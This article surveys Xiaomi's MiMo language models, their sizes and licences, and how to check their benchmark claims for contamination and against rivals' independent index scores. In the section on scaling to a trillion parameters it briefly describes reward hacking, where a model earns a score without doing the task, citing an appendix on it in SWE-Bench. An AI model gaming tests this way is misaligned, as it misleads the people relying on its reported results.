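# Xiaomi's MiMo models among China's open-weight AI developers: reception, independent tests and criticism

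## Xiaomi, its MiMo models and their Chinese rivals

MiMo is a family of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write prose or code on request. Xiaomi, the Chinese company that develops them, is better known for smartphones, tablets, home appliances and, more recently, electric cars (Mehta, 2026, *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT*). It released its first MiMo model in April 2025 and its latest pair, V2.6-Flash and V2.6-Pro, in September 2026. The models changed so much in size and purpose between those releases that a claim about "MiMo" is hard to interpret without knowing which model it concerns.

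### The terms

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers learned in training. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers who do not run a model themselves pay by the token to use it on someone else's servers through an API. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, gives Xiaomi's price for V2.6-Pro as $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens.

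An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The term covers less than "open source" does. Xiaomi said it was "open-sourcing everything" when it released V2-Flash, but the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers publish, found the weights and a technical report but no training code or datasheet describing the data. Outsiders can therefore run, test and modify V2-Flash, but they cannot search its training data for test questions.

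Open weights also keep a model available after its developer withdraws it. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026), Xiaomi removed V2.5 and V2.5-Pro from its API on 21 October 2026, after a week of redirecting requests for them to V2.6 models. Anyone who requested V2.5-Pro through the API that week was therefore testing V2.6-Pro, but those who had downloaded the V2.5-Pro weights could still test the original model.

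Model sizes are given as total and active parameters, and the difference matters for MiMo. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter to produce every token, so a bigger model needs more computation. A mixture of experts splits most of the network into many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Active parameters are the part of the total that a single token passes through. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, but memory use depends on the total because all the experts have to be loaded.

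LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's dimensions. Of V2-Flash's 48 layers, 47 contain 256 experts each, for a total of 12,032. Each expert has about 25 million parameters (three grids of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers), so together they hold some 303 billion of the model's 309 billion. For each token, the router picks 8 experts in each of the 47 layers, or 376 in total, with about 9.5 billion parameters. The parts that all tokens share bring the total to 15 billion active parameters, roughly 5% of the model.

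A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For RL on MiMo-7B, the first of the family, Xiaomi used 130,000 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a fixed rule could check, according to LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025). Franzen reports that each training step for V2.6-Pro used 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Thirty such steps come to about 750,000 attempts, and the average attempt ran to between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In these attempts the model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps to run commands, open files and search.

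A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AIME, which recurs in MiMo's history, is a US school mathematics competition whose 30 problems a year are also used to test models, with each problem worth 3.3 percentage points. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, produced by an independent testing firm, combines several benchmarks. The firm changes the component tests from version to version, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The usual concern about any public benchmark is contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close copies appear in the training data and raise a model's score without improving its ability.

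### The releases

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | April 2025 | 7 billion, all active | MIT | Reasoning in mathematics and code |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion total, 15 billion active | MIT | Fast, cheap reasoning, coding and agent work |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | Over 1 trillion total, 42 billion active | Proprietary, API only | Long agent tasks |
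| MiMo-V2.5 | April 2026 | 310 billion total | MIT | Agent work with text, image, video and audio input |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion total, 42 billion active | MIT | Software engineering and long agent tasks, text only |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | 310 billion total, 15 billion active | MIT | High-volume, low-cost work with the same four kinds of input |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 1.02 trillion total, 42 billion active | MIT | Flagship for agents, with the same four kinds of input |

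Xiaomi released V2.5 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. The company says this allows commercial use and further training without additional permission.

V2-Pro is the exception in the licence column because it launched as a closed model. At the launch, Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo team, raised the prospect of an open release once the models were stable enough, according to heise online's *Xiaomi's new AI model*. About six weeks later, Xiaomi instead released the weights of its successor, V2.5-Pro, which had entered public testing on 23 April and whose weights came out later that month. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers post open models, shows collections for MiMo-7B, V2-Flash, V2.5 and V2.6 but none for V2-Pro. Results obtained with V2-Pro in March 2026 therefore describe a closed model, even though the MiMo family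 is known for openness.

The same page labels V2.6-Pro as 524B and V2.6-Flash as 159B, about half the parameter counts Xiaomi states. The likely cause is compression, since a file that packs two parameters into each stored number would show half the true count.

Xiaomi also released V2-Omni, for images and speech, and V2-TTS, which generates speech, in the same week as V2-Pro. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that V2.6 came with research resources for reinforcement learning and a small model called MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. "Distill" refers to training a small model on the output of a large one, and "Qwen" suggests that the base model comes from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model is similar in size to MiMo-7B but is not an update of it.

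In early December 2026, V2.6 was still Xiaomi's newest MiMo generation. The latest news came on 20 November, when TecStudio's *Xiaomi MiMo libera modelo UltraSpeed para assinantes Pro e Max* (2026) reported that some subscribers had temporary access to a variant of V2.6-Pro that produces output up to 20 times faster, by Xiaomi's own figure.

Luo has said that the planned MiMo-V3 will have a new architecture built around a technique named HySparse2, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026). The technique changes attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it and that requires a great deal of computation in long texts. V2-Flash already reduces this computation by having 39 of its 48 layers cover only 128 tokens, while the other nine cover the whole text. *HySparse2* (2026) reports that using fewer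 than nine full-text layers in that design significantly reduces accuracy, whereas the new technique works with five. TechNode reports that the technique cuts the computation needed to read a one-million-token input fivefold. This figure comes from Xiaomi and is promising for cost, but it does not measure how capable V3 will be.

### From 7 billion parameters to a trillion

V2-Flash has about 44 times as many total parameters as MiMo-7B, and V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro have about 146 times as many. But V2-Flash has only about twice as many active parameters as MiMo-7B, and the two Pro models about six times as many, which is why Xiaomi can sell access to the big models so cheaply. The larger models also need far more memory. At one byte per parameter, MiMo-7B takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer, while V2.5-Pro needs about a terabyte and a rack of specialised chips. The claim that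 "anyone can run it" is therefore true of MiMo-7B, but for the Pro models "anyone" mostly means any company that has a data centre or can afford to rent one.

Xiaomi built MiMo-7B to solve self-contained mathematics and programming problems, but V2.5-Pro is meant for jobs that last hours. In Xiaomi's own test, V2.5-Pro wrote a complete compiler for a university course project in 4.3 hours, using tools 672 times. Tests of such work have their own weaknesses. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task. The V2-Flash report has an appendix on reward hacking in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

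For these reasons, a criticism of MiMo-7B does not automatically apply to V2-Flash or V2.6-Pro. If MiMo-7B's AIME scores were partly due to contamination, that would be a finding about one small model from 2025. However, Xiaomi's engineers write that the training recipe for V2-Flash, including its data processing, largely follows that of MiMo-7B, so a fault in how they filtered text in 2025 could have passed into the larger model. Finding such a fault would be a good reason to test V2-Flash for it. Similarly, V2.6-Pro's good showing in September 2026 is no evidence that Xiaomi's claims of April 2025 were sound.

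### Luo Fuli and the MiMo team

The technical reports are credited to a team called LLM-Core Xiaomi. Its public face is Luo Fuli, a researcher who came from DeepSeek, where, according to heise online, she worked on the R1 reasoning model. Chinese technology media reported her move to Xiaomi in November 2025. Xiaomi had released MiMo-7B, a reasoning model it trained from scratch, more than six months earlier, which contradicts the popular account that she brought the company into language models. It is harder to tell whether Xiaomi began work on V2-Flash before or after she joined. The model came out a month after the reports, and planning and building a model trained on 27 trillion tokens takes longer than that, but she may have started before the press reported her move. Xiaomi clearly released V2-Pro, V2.5 and V2.6 during her time there.

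Xiaomi seems to value the result. TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that the company had promoted Luo to level 22, its highest rank. Xiaomi announced the promotion internally on 22 September 2026, the day of the V2.6 release.

### The rivals

MiMo is often compared with models from five other Chinese developers. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, became famous worldwide with R1 in January 2025. Its flagship is now V4.1 Pro, and V4.1 Flash is a cheaper version. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops Qwen. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026) includes the top Qwen model, Qwen3.8 Max, among the competitors. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and its flagship was Kimi K3 when MiMo-V2.6 was released. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua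 University, makes the GLM models and had reached GLM-5.3 by then. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released M3 in June 2026, and *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites it as an open-weight model.

Most of these names date from September 2026, and they become outdated quickly. Within a week of the V2.6 release, TechNode carried a report that an identifier for a Kimi K3.1 had appeared in Moonshot's systems. A rival's flagship may also not be open, since Alibaba kept the weights of several earlier Max models to itself. Of the five, only Alibaba resembles Xiaomi in funding its models from a large business in something else, while the others are primarily AI companies.

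### Four questions for any claim about MiMo

Xiaomi's launch page for V2-Pro is a convenient place to practise on, because statements of very different weight stand side by side there.

Xiaomi wrote that its engineers found working with V2-Pro close to working with Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic. Xiaomi's page does not include enough information to repeat the comparison.

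On the same page, Xiaomi cites eighth place worldwide in the Artificial Analysis ranking. An outside firm measured this result, though Xiaomi chose which ranking to quote.

As evidence of who uses the model, Xiaomi pointed to an anonymous trial in which programming tools called it most often. Such usage figures usually come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models and publishes usage rankings. They show that people tried a model, and sometimes that they kept using it, but they depend on price and free offers as well as quality.

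Caixin's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models in $8.7 Billion Bet* (2026) appeared two days after the launch. The $8.7 billion budget is evidence that Xiaomi, a maker of phones and cars, intends to become a serious developer of large models. Whether it has become one depends on the answers to the other three questions.

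## How to check the benchmark claims for the first, small MiMo model

When Xiaomi released MiMo-7B on 30 April 2025, it said the final version, MiMo-7B-RL, beat OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview at mathematics and programming. Both were reasoning models from late 2024, and QwQ had more than four times as many parameters as MiMo. All three models are now obsolete, so the comparison is no longer useful for choosing one. It is still good practice in checking benchmark claims, because Xiaomi published the weights and detailed score tables, and Alibaba published similar tables for its own small models within weeks.

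### The claim and its reception

According to the technical report, *MiMo*, MiMo-7B-RL scored 55.4% on AIME 2025, 4.7 points above o1-mini and 23 above QwQ-32B-Preview. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming-contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025, it scored 57.8%, against 53.8% for o1-mini and 41.9% for QwQ. A model's answers vary between attempts, so Xiaomi averaged the results of 32 attempts at each AIME problem and 8 at each programming problem.

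The report's abstract also claims that the model beats o1-mini in general reasoning, but Xiaomi's own table contradicts this. In the table, o1-mini leads on all five general benchmarks, including by 22 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 24 on a test of following instructions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL* page on Hugging Face makes a weaker claim, describing the model as "matching" o1-mini. The claim about mathematics and code is the one worth testing.

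Xiaomi trained the base model on about 25 trillion tokens. Mathematics and code made up roughly 70% of the later training text, and about 10% of the text in the last stage was synthetic, written by stronger reasoning models. Xiaomi then used supervised fine-tuning on about 500,000 worked answers, many of them also from other models, followed by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mathematics and 30,000 programming problems. The AIME 2025 score rose from 24.3% for the base model to 44.3% after fine-tuning and 55.4% after reinforcement learning.

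Bloomberg reported the claim but said it had not verified the figures, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Xiaomi Unveils Its Open-Source AI Model 'MiMo'*. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter wrote that "these benchmark numbers cannot be real for a 7b model". Someone replied that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, had comparable scores. Several people assumed that Xiaomi had trained on the tests, but none of them offered evidence. One user who had run the model found it "pretty solid" but slow because its reasoning was so long, and thought one of Alibaba's new mixture-of-experts models was the better compromise.

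### The choice of opponents

Xiaomi compared MiMo with two models that their makers had already replaced, OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. OpenAI had released o3-mini in January 2025 and Alibaba the finished QwQ-32B in March. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 69.5% on AIME 2025 for the finished QwQ, more than twice the preview's score in Xiaomi's table.

The comparison with Qwen3 is more awkward for Xiaomi. Alibaba released Qwen3 a day before MiMo came out, and it includes models of about MiMo's size. The Decoder's *Xiaomi introduces MiMo-7B, a compact model for math and coding tasks* mentioned two Qwen3 models alongside Xiaomi's claim, but only for programming. The gap between MiMo and Qwen3 shows in mathematics.

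| Model | Figures from | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | Xiaomi | 68.2 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| o1-mini | Xiaomi | 63.6 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Xiaomi | 50.0 | 32.4 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Xiaomi | 69.7 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 69.7 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | 73.8 | 65.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 76.0 | 67.3 | 57.5 |

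Alibaba and Xiaomi tested differently. On AIME, Alibaba averaged scores over 64 attempts and allowed up to 38,912 tokens per answer, while Xiaomi averaged over 32 attempts and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. The longer limit can help on hard problems. Alibaba's LiveCodeBench problems start in October 2024 and Xiaomi's in August 2024.

DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B appears in both Xiaomi's and Alibaba's tables, which gives a rough idea of how much the test settings matter. Its AIME 2024 scores are identical, probably because both companies copied DeepSeek's published figure. But Alibaba's figure is 3.7 points lower than Xiaomi's on AIME 2025 and 7.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba's set-up therefore does not seem to inflate scores, and is unlikely to explain Qwen3-4B's 10-point lead over MiMo on AIME 2025. In programming, MiMo appears to be level with Qwen3-8B, but if Alibaba's version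 of the test lowers scores by close to 7.6 points, Qwen3-8B is probably ahead there too.

Qwen3 was a day old when MiMo launched, so Xiaomi could hardly have included it in the launch table. Xiaomi also left Qwen3 out of the comparison when it revised the report after 30 May to add results for an updated model.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also contains the best answer to the commenter who thought the numbers impossible. Alibaba usually trained its small models by distillation from larger ones. As an experiment, it also took a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning instead, which raised AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% and AIME 2025 from 42.8% to 55.5%. MiMo's reinforcement learning took it from 58.7% to 68.2% and from 44.3% to 55.4%. So two companies using similar methods on models of similar size ended up within a point of each other on both contests.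 MiMo's scores look normal for a small model in the spring of 2025. (Further distillation took Alibaba's model to 65.5% on AIME 2025 with about a tenth of the computing time, which largely explains why Qwen3 was ahead.)

### How much 30 problems can tell

A lead of 4.7 points on a 30-problem test is 1.4 problems, and whether it is meaningful depends on the claim. If the claim is only that MiMo scored higher on these 30 problems, the relevant noise is the variation between attempts, and averaging 32 attempts leaves a standard error of at most 1.6 points per model. Such averaging is common practice, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) attributes this to the small size of tests like AIME.

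Readers usually take such a claim to mean that one model is better at competition mathematics in general. In that case the 30 problems are a sample, and another year's contest would have given other scores. The standard error from the choice of problems is at most

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.554 × 0.446/30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points, where p is the score and n the number of problems. It reaches that maximum if the model solves some problems every time and the others never. Extra attempts at the same problems do not reduce it.

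Both models were tested on the same contest problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. An unusually hard set therefore lowers both scores, and its effect mostly cancels out of the gap between them. If the models had been tested on different contests, the standard error of the gap could be as large as 12.9 points (9.1 × √2), and a lead of 4.7 would be meaningless. With the same problems, the standard error is roughly 12.9 × √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' success rates across the problems. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 5.8 points, which is still more than the lead. The lead would equal two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously, only if r were about 0.97. Xiaomi reports only averages, so calculating r would require running both models again.

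If the models got the same result on 24 problems, and MiMo alone solved four of the other six while o1-mini alone solved two, MiMo's lead would be bigger than the one Xiaomi reported. Chance could still explain it, because a fair coin comes up heads at least four times in six throws about a third of the time.

The comparison with QwQ-32B-Preview is much more reliable. MiMo's 23-point lead amounts to about seven problems, and even with a correlation of 0.5 it is more than two and a half standard errors. MiMo also leads o1-mini on every other mathematics and programming test in the table, by 2.5 to 5.8 points, which makes a small real advantage over o1-mini more likely than the AIME 2025 result alone does. However, an error that favours MiMo on every test, such as contamination, could also produce these consistent leads.

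### Could MiMo have seen the answers?

*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the dates of AIME 2025 as 6 and 12 February 2025. The contest took place five months after OpenAI released o1-mini and eleven weeks before Xiaomi released MiMo, so of the two, only MiMo could have trained on the published problems. A model that finished training before the contest could still have trained on similar problems. According to *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, found that similar versions of several of the problems were online before the contest.

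Test problems could have entered MiMo's training data through ordinary web pages. Xiaomi built its own tool for extracting text because the usual ones lost equations and code, and it took particular care with mathematics pages and forums, where people post contest solutions. The report describes removing duplicate pages at this stage but does not mention removing test questions.

Test problems could also have entered the training data through a less obvious route, synthetic data. Xiaomi collected mathematics and programming problems and had stronger models solve them. If the collection included an AIME problem, MiMo would have trained on a full worked solution, possibly many times, since Xiaomi found that it could repeat this kind of data for a very large number of passes without harm.

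Test questions could also have leaked into the problems used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Xiaomi deleted every fine-tuning question that shared a run of 16 units of text with a test, but this method can miss translated or reworded questions. It says that it "carefully" removed test items from the mathematics problems for RL, without saying how, and makes no such statement about the programming problems. *Seirênes* (2026) warns that AIME 2024 may overlap with public collections of RL problems. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with its training and validation sets, which included DAPO, a popular RL collection. It dropped 55 problems because of overlap, but only one of those came from 2024 or later. This suggests that public RL collections mostly contain older contests,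 although Xiaomi also used problems that it has not published.

Readers can quickly check for memorisation, without access to the model, by comparing its scores on an older and a newer test. MiMo's score fell by 12.8 points between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and o1-mini's fell by 12.9. If MiMo had memorised the older contest and o1-mini had not, MiMo's score should have fallen further. The similar drops are mildly reassuring but not conclusive. MiMo may have been trained on both contests, which would raise both scores and leave the drop unchanged. o1-mini may have been trained on AIME 2024, which was public for seven months before the model's release. Each drop is also very uncertain because it compares scores on two different sets of 30 problems.

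A large drop in score would not prove memorisation either, because one year's exam can be harder than another's. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The model reached a conclusion less often on the 2025 problems, but it was correct every time it did.

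The programming claims can be checked somewhat better. Xiaomi also ran LiveCodeBench v6, whose problems date from February to the end of April 2025. The latest of them probably appeared too late to be used in MiMo's training. MiMo scored 49.3% on v6, 8.5 points lower than on v5, while o1-mini dropped 7 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B dropped 21. If MiMo had heavily memorised the v5 problems, its score should have dropped more than it did.

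### What a real audit looks like

The best-known investigation of this kind concerns Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models and began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes running RL on mathematics problems with rewards given at random instead of for correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often did nothing for Meta's Llama 3 or for OLMo 2, an American open model. Because random rewards carry no information about mathematics, the training must have brought out something that Qwen already had.

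Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that this came from memorizing the test. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a set newer than both models. Qwen completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in this way and none from AIME 2025.

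They then repeated the random-reward experiment on problems that no model could have memorised. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, then trained Qwen on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

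Researchers still disagree about why random rewards worked. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in the training method that strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in computer code, and the share of its answers that did so rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several such papers, including this one, measured the starting scores too low, which exaggerates any gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and considers the question open. The completed problems are strong evidence of contamination whichever explanation is right, since a model can hardly guess the exact second half of a long question repeatedly.

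Qwen3 may also have seen AIME 2024 problems in training. In the extended version of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the base model of Qwen3-8B was given the first 60% of each of the 30 problems and completed seven of them. AIME 2025 is therefore the better of the two contests for comparing MiMo with Qwen3, though it was also public before either model came out.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for MiMo-7B, or an independent rerun of its scores, so the suspicion that it was trained on its tests is unconfirmed.

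The closest available check is an audit of a later and much larger model, MiMo-V2.5-Base. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models continue generating text after they had answered a test question, and checked whether they produced other questions from the same test with the reference answers. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, an old and widely copied set of programming problems, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% and Tencent's 6.7%. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced none of MATH-500, and AIME was not among the 20 benchmarks. The HumanEval result shows that Xiaomi's filtering failed badly at least once. It probably had not failed in the same way in 2025, because MiMo-7B-Base scored only 51.8% on HumanEval, less than Qwen2.5-7B, and a model that had memorized most of the answers should have scored far higher.

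The weights of MiMo-7B-Base are public, so anyone with a good home computer could test whether it memorized the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems. They could give it the first 60% of each problem and compare its continuations with those of a model that predates both contests. The missing part has to be long enough, because short endings are often easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* ran this kind of test on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and flagged 15.7% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer missing words, but none of those with 25 or more. A clean result would not completely rule out contamination, because a model can learn from a reworded solution without being able to recite the question.

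### The update of May 2025

On 30 May 2025, a month after the launch, Xiaomi released a new version, MiMo-7B-RL-0530. Xiaomi had increased the fine-tuning data from about 500,000 examples to 6 million and the maximum answer length in RL from 32,000 tokens to 48,000. The AIME 2024 score rose from 68.2% to 80.1%, just above the 79.8% that Xiaomi quotes for DeepSeek's R1, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 55.4% to 70.2%. The gain on LiveCodeBench v5 was much smaller, from 57.8% to 60.9%.

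Some of the improvement may come from the limit on answer length, which Xiaomi raised from 32,000 tokens for the old version to 48,000 for the new one. The new version still leads o1-mini by 19.5 points on AIME 2025, or nearly six problems, and the choice of problems is much less likely to explain that lead than the original version's 1.4-point lead. The new version also beats Qwen3-8B's 67.3%, but by less than one problem and with a higher token limit than Qwen3-8B had.

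The May update makes it easier to believe that a 7-billion-parameter model could beat o1-mini at competition mathematics in the spring of 2025. It is weaker evidence that the April model did, because the May version is a different model with twelve times as much fine-tuning data. Xiaomi also tested both versions itself on the same public problems, so if any of those problems had leaked into its data, both sets of scores would be too high.

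## How to compare MiMo with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on independent tests

Artificial Analysis has independently tested Xiaomi's flagships since V2-Flash. It runs every model in its Intelligence Index with the same prompts and settings, and the index is the easiest place to compare MiMo with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. However, the scores are easy to misread because Artificial Analysis changed the component tests at least five times between December 2025 and October 2026.

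### What the index combines

Version 5 of the index, introduced on 27 October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. Four count for 15% each. AA-Briefcase consists of office projects with thousands of files, and FrontierCode 2.0 requires changes to real software that its maintainers would accept. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of research tasks at the command line, and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. The other five make up 40% and cover exam questions, research physics, long documents, business software and general command-line work. Nearly all of the index is in English, so it is a poor guide to how well a model handles Chinese.

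Language models do some of the grading. The judges for AA-Briefcase come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models in the ranking, and none comes from a Chinese developer. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce bias towards any one model family. It also has customers in the industry it rates, as it sells subscriptions to AI labs and other companies, starting at $3,000 a quarter.

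A one-point lead in the index is close to a tie, but a seven-point lead is probably real. Applying the formula used above for AIME to each test in version 5, and combining the results by weight, gives a standard error of at most about 1.7 points for a model's total. The standard error of the gap between two models is about 1.1 points if their results correlate at 0.8. Earlier versions had different tests, but their margins of error were probably similar.

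### MiMo's scores from version to version

| Date | Version | MiMo | Rivals at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Before 4.0 | V2-Flash 66 | |
| March 2026 | 4.0 | V2-Pro 49, V2-Flash 41 | GLM-5 50, Kimi K2.5 47, Qwen3.5 45 |
| April 2026 | 4.0 | V2.5-Pro 54 | Kimi K2.6 54, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | V2.5-Pro 42 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, MiniMax M3 44, Kimi K2.6 43 |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | V2.6-Pro 46, V2.5-Pro 26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39, DeepSeek V4.1 Pro 36 |
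| October 2026 | 5 | No score in the announcement | Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, GLM-5.3 32, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October update) 32 |

V2-Flash scored 66 when it came out, according to a launch post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Three months later, Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) gave it 41. The model had not become worse, but in January the firm had replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, including AIME 2025, on which V2-Flash had scored 96%. If ten tests are weighted equally, replacing one on which a model scores 96% with one on which it scores 10% lowers its average by 8.6 points.

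V2-Flash scored 41 and V2-Pro scored 49, both on version 4.0, so the 8-point gap is a real difference. The rise to 54 for V2.5-Pro is also real. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed V2.5-Pro level with Kimi K2.6 at the top of the open-weight models. The best proprietary model, GPT-5.5, scored 60.

Version 4.1 of the index, released in June, changed the models' order as well as their scores. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of the ranking from 7 June, has V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. Nine days later Artificial Analysis (2026) published the new version, which made the agent tasks harder and dropped a test of following instructions. V2.5-Pro fell by about 12 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 or 8 and GPT-5.5 by 5, which put DeepSeek two points ahead of MiMo. V2.5-Pro may have fallen more because it was relatively weak at long agent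 tasks or because its training suited the older tests unusually well, and the totals fit both explanations.

By August, V2.5-Pro was well behind the leading models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the Qwen model "truly astonishing" because it has only 27 billion parameters and scored one point below the best models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. It scored ten points higher than V2.5-Pro had in June, with about a fortieth of the parameters.

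In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also added private tests in version 4.2 "to prevent gaming" and removed a science test that had become too easy. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced one agent test and upgraded another, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. V2.5-Pro scores 26 on version 4.3, less than half its April score.

V2.5-Pro's score of 26 is probably a measurement, although Artificial Analysis sometimes publishes an estimate before it has finished testing a model. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* has a label for estimates in its chart legend, but does not attach it to the model's score in the summary or table. The page also gives a cost of $0.05 per task for the model, a figure that normally comes from running the tests, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* repeats the 26 for the slightly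 later version 4.3.2. None of the other MiMo scores in the table above is labelled as an estimate in the firm's launch articles.

V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the same version, up from V2.5-Pro's 26, a gain of 20 points in five months from a model of the same size. V2.5-Pro's score of 54 from April came from a different version, so comparing it with 46 would wrongly suggest that Xiaomi's new model was worse than its old one.

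That gain took MiMo to first place among 114 large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*. The two DeepSeek models scored 7 and 10 points lower, by Franzen's figures. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max were also behind, and that the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53.

### What the total hides

V2-Pro's best result in March 2026 was on GDPval-AA, which tests work such as preparing documents and spreadsheets. Judges compare two models' output for the same task, and the firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings. V2-Pro scored 1426, GLM-5 1406, Kimi K2.5 1283 and Qwen3.5 1209, while GPT-5.4 scored 1667. On the usual Elo formula, V2-Pro would win about 53% of comparisons with GLM-5 and 70% with Kimi K2.5, but lose four out of five to GPT-5.4. These ratings can't be compared with later ones,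 because the firm reset the scale in June so that human performance equals 1000.

V2-Pro's hallucination rate was 30%, down from 48% for V2-Flash. This does not mean that 30% of its answers were false. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and the rest are mostly questions it declines. A second figure, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and V2-Pro's was 5. If c is the percentage correct, then

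c − 0.30 × (100 − c) = 5,

which gives c ≈ 27. V2-Pro thus answered about 27% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and declined roughly half. GLM-5 had an Omniscience Index of 2, Kimi K2.5 −8 and Qwen3.5 −30, so in March caution was one of MiMo's advantages over its Chinese rivals.

V2.5-Pro did not increase that advantage. It scored 4, although its total was five points higher than V2-Pro's. Kimi K2.6 had moved ahead with 6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored −10 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.

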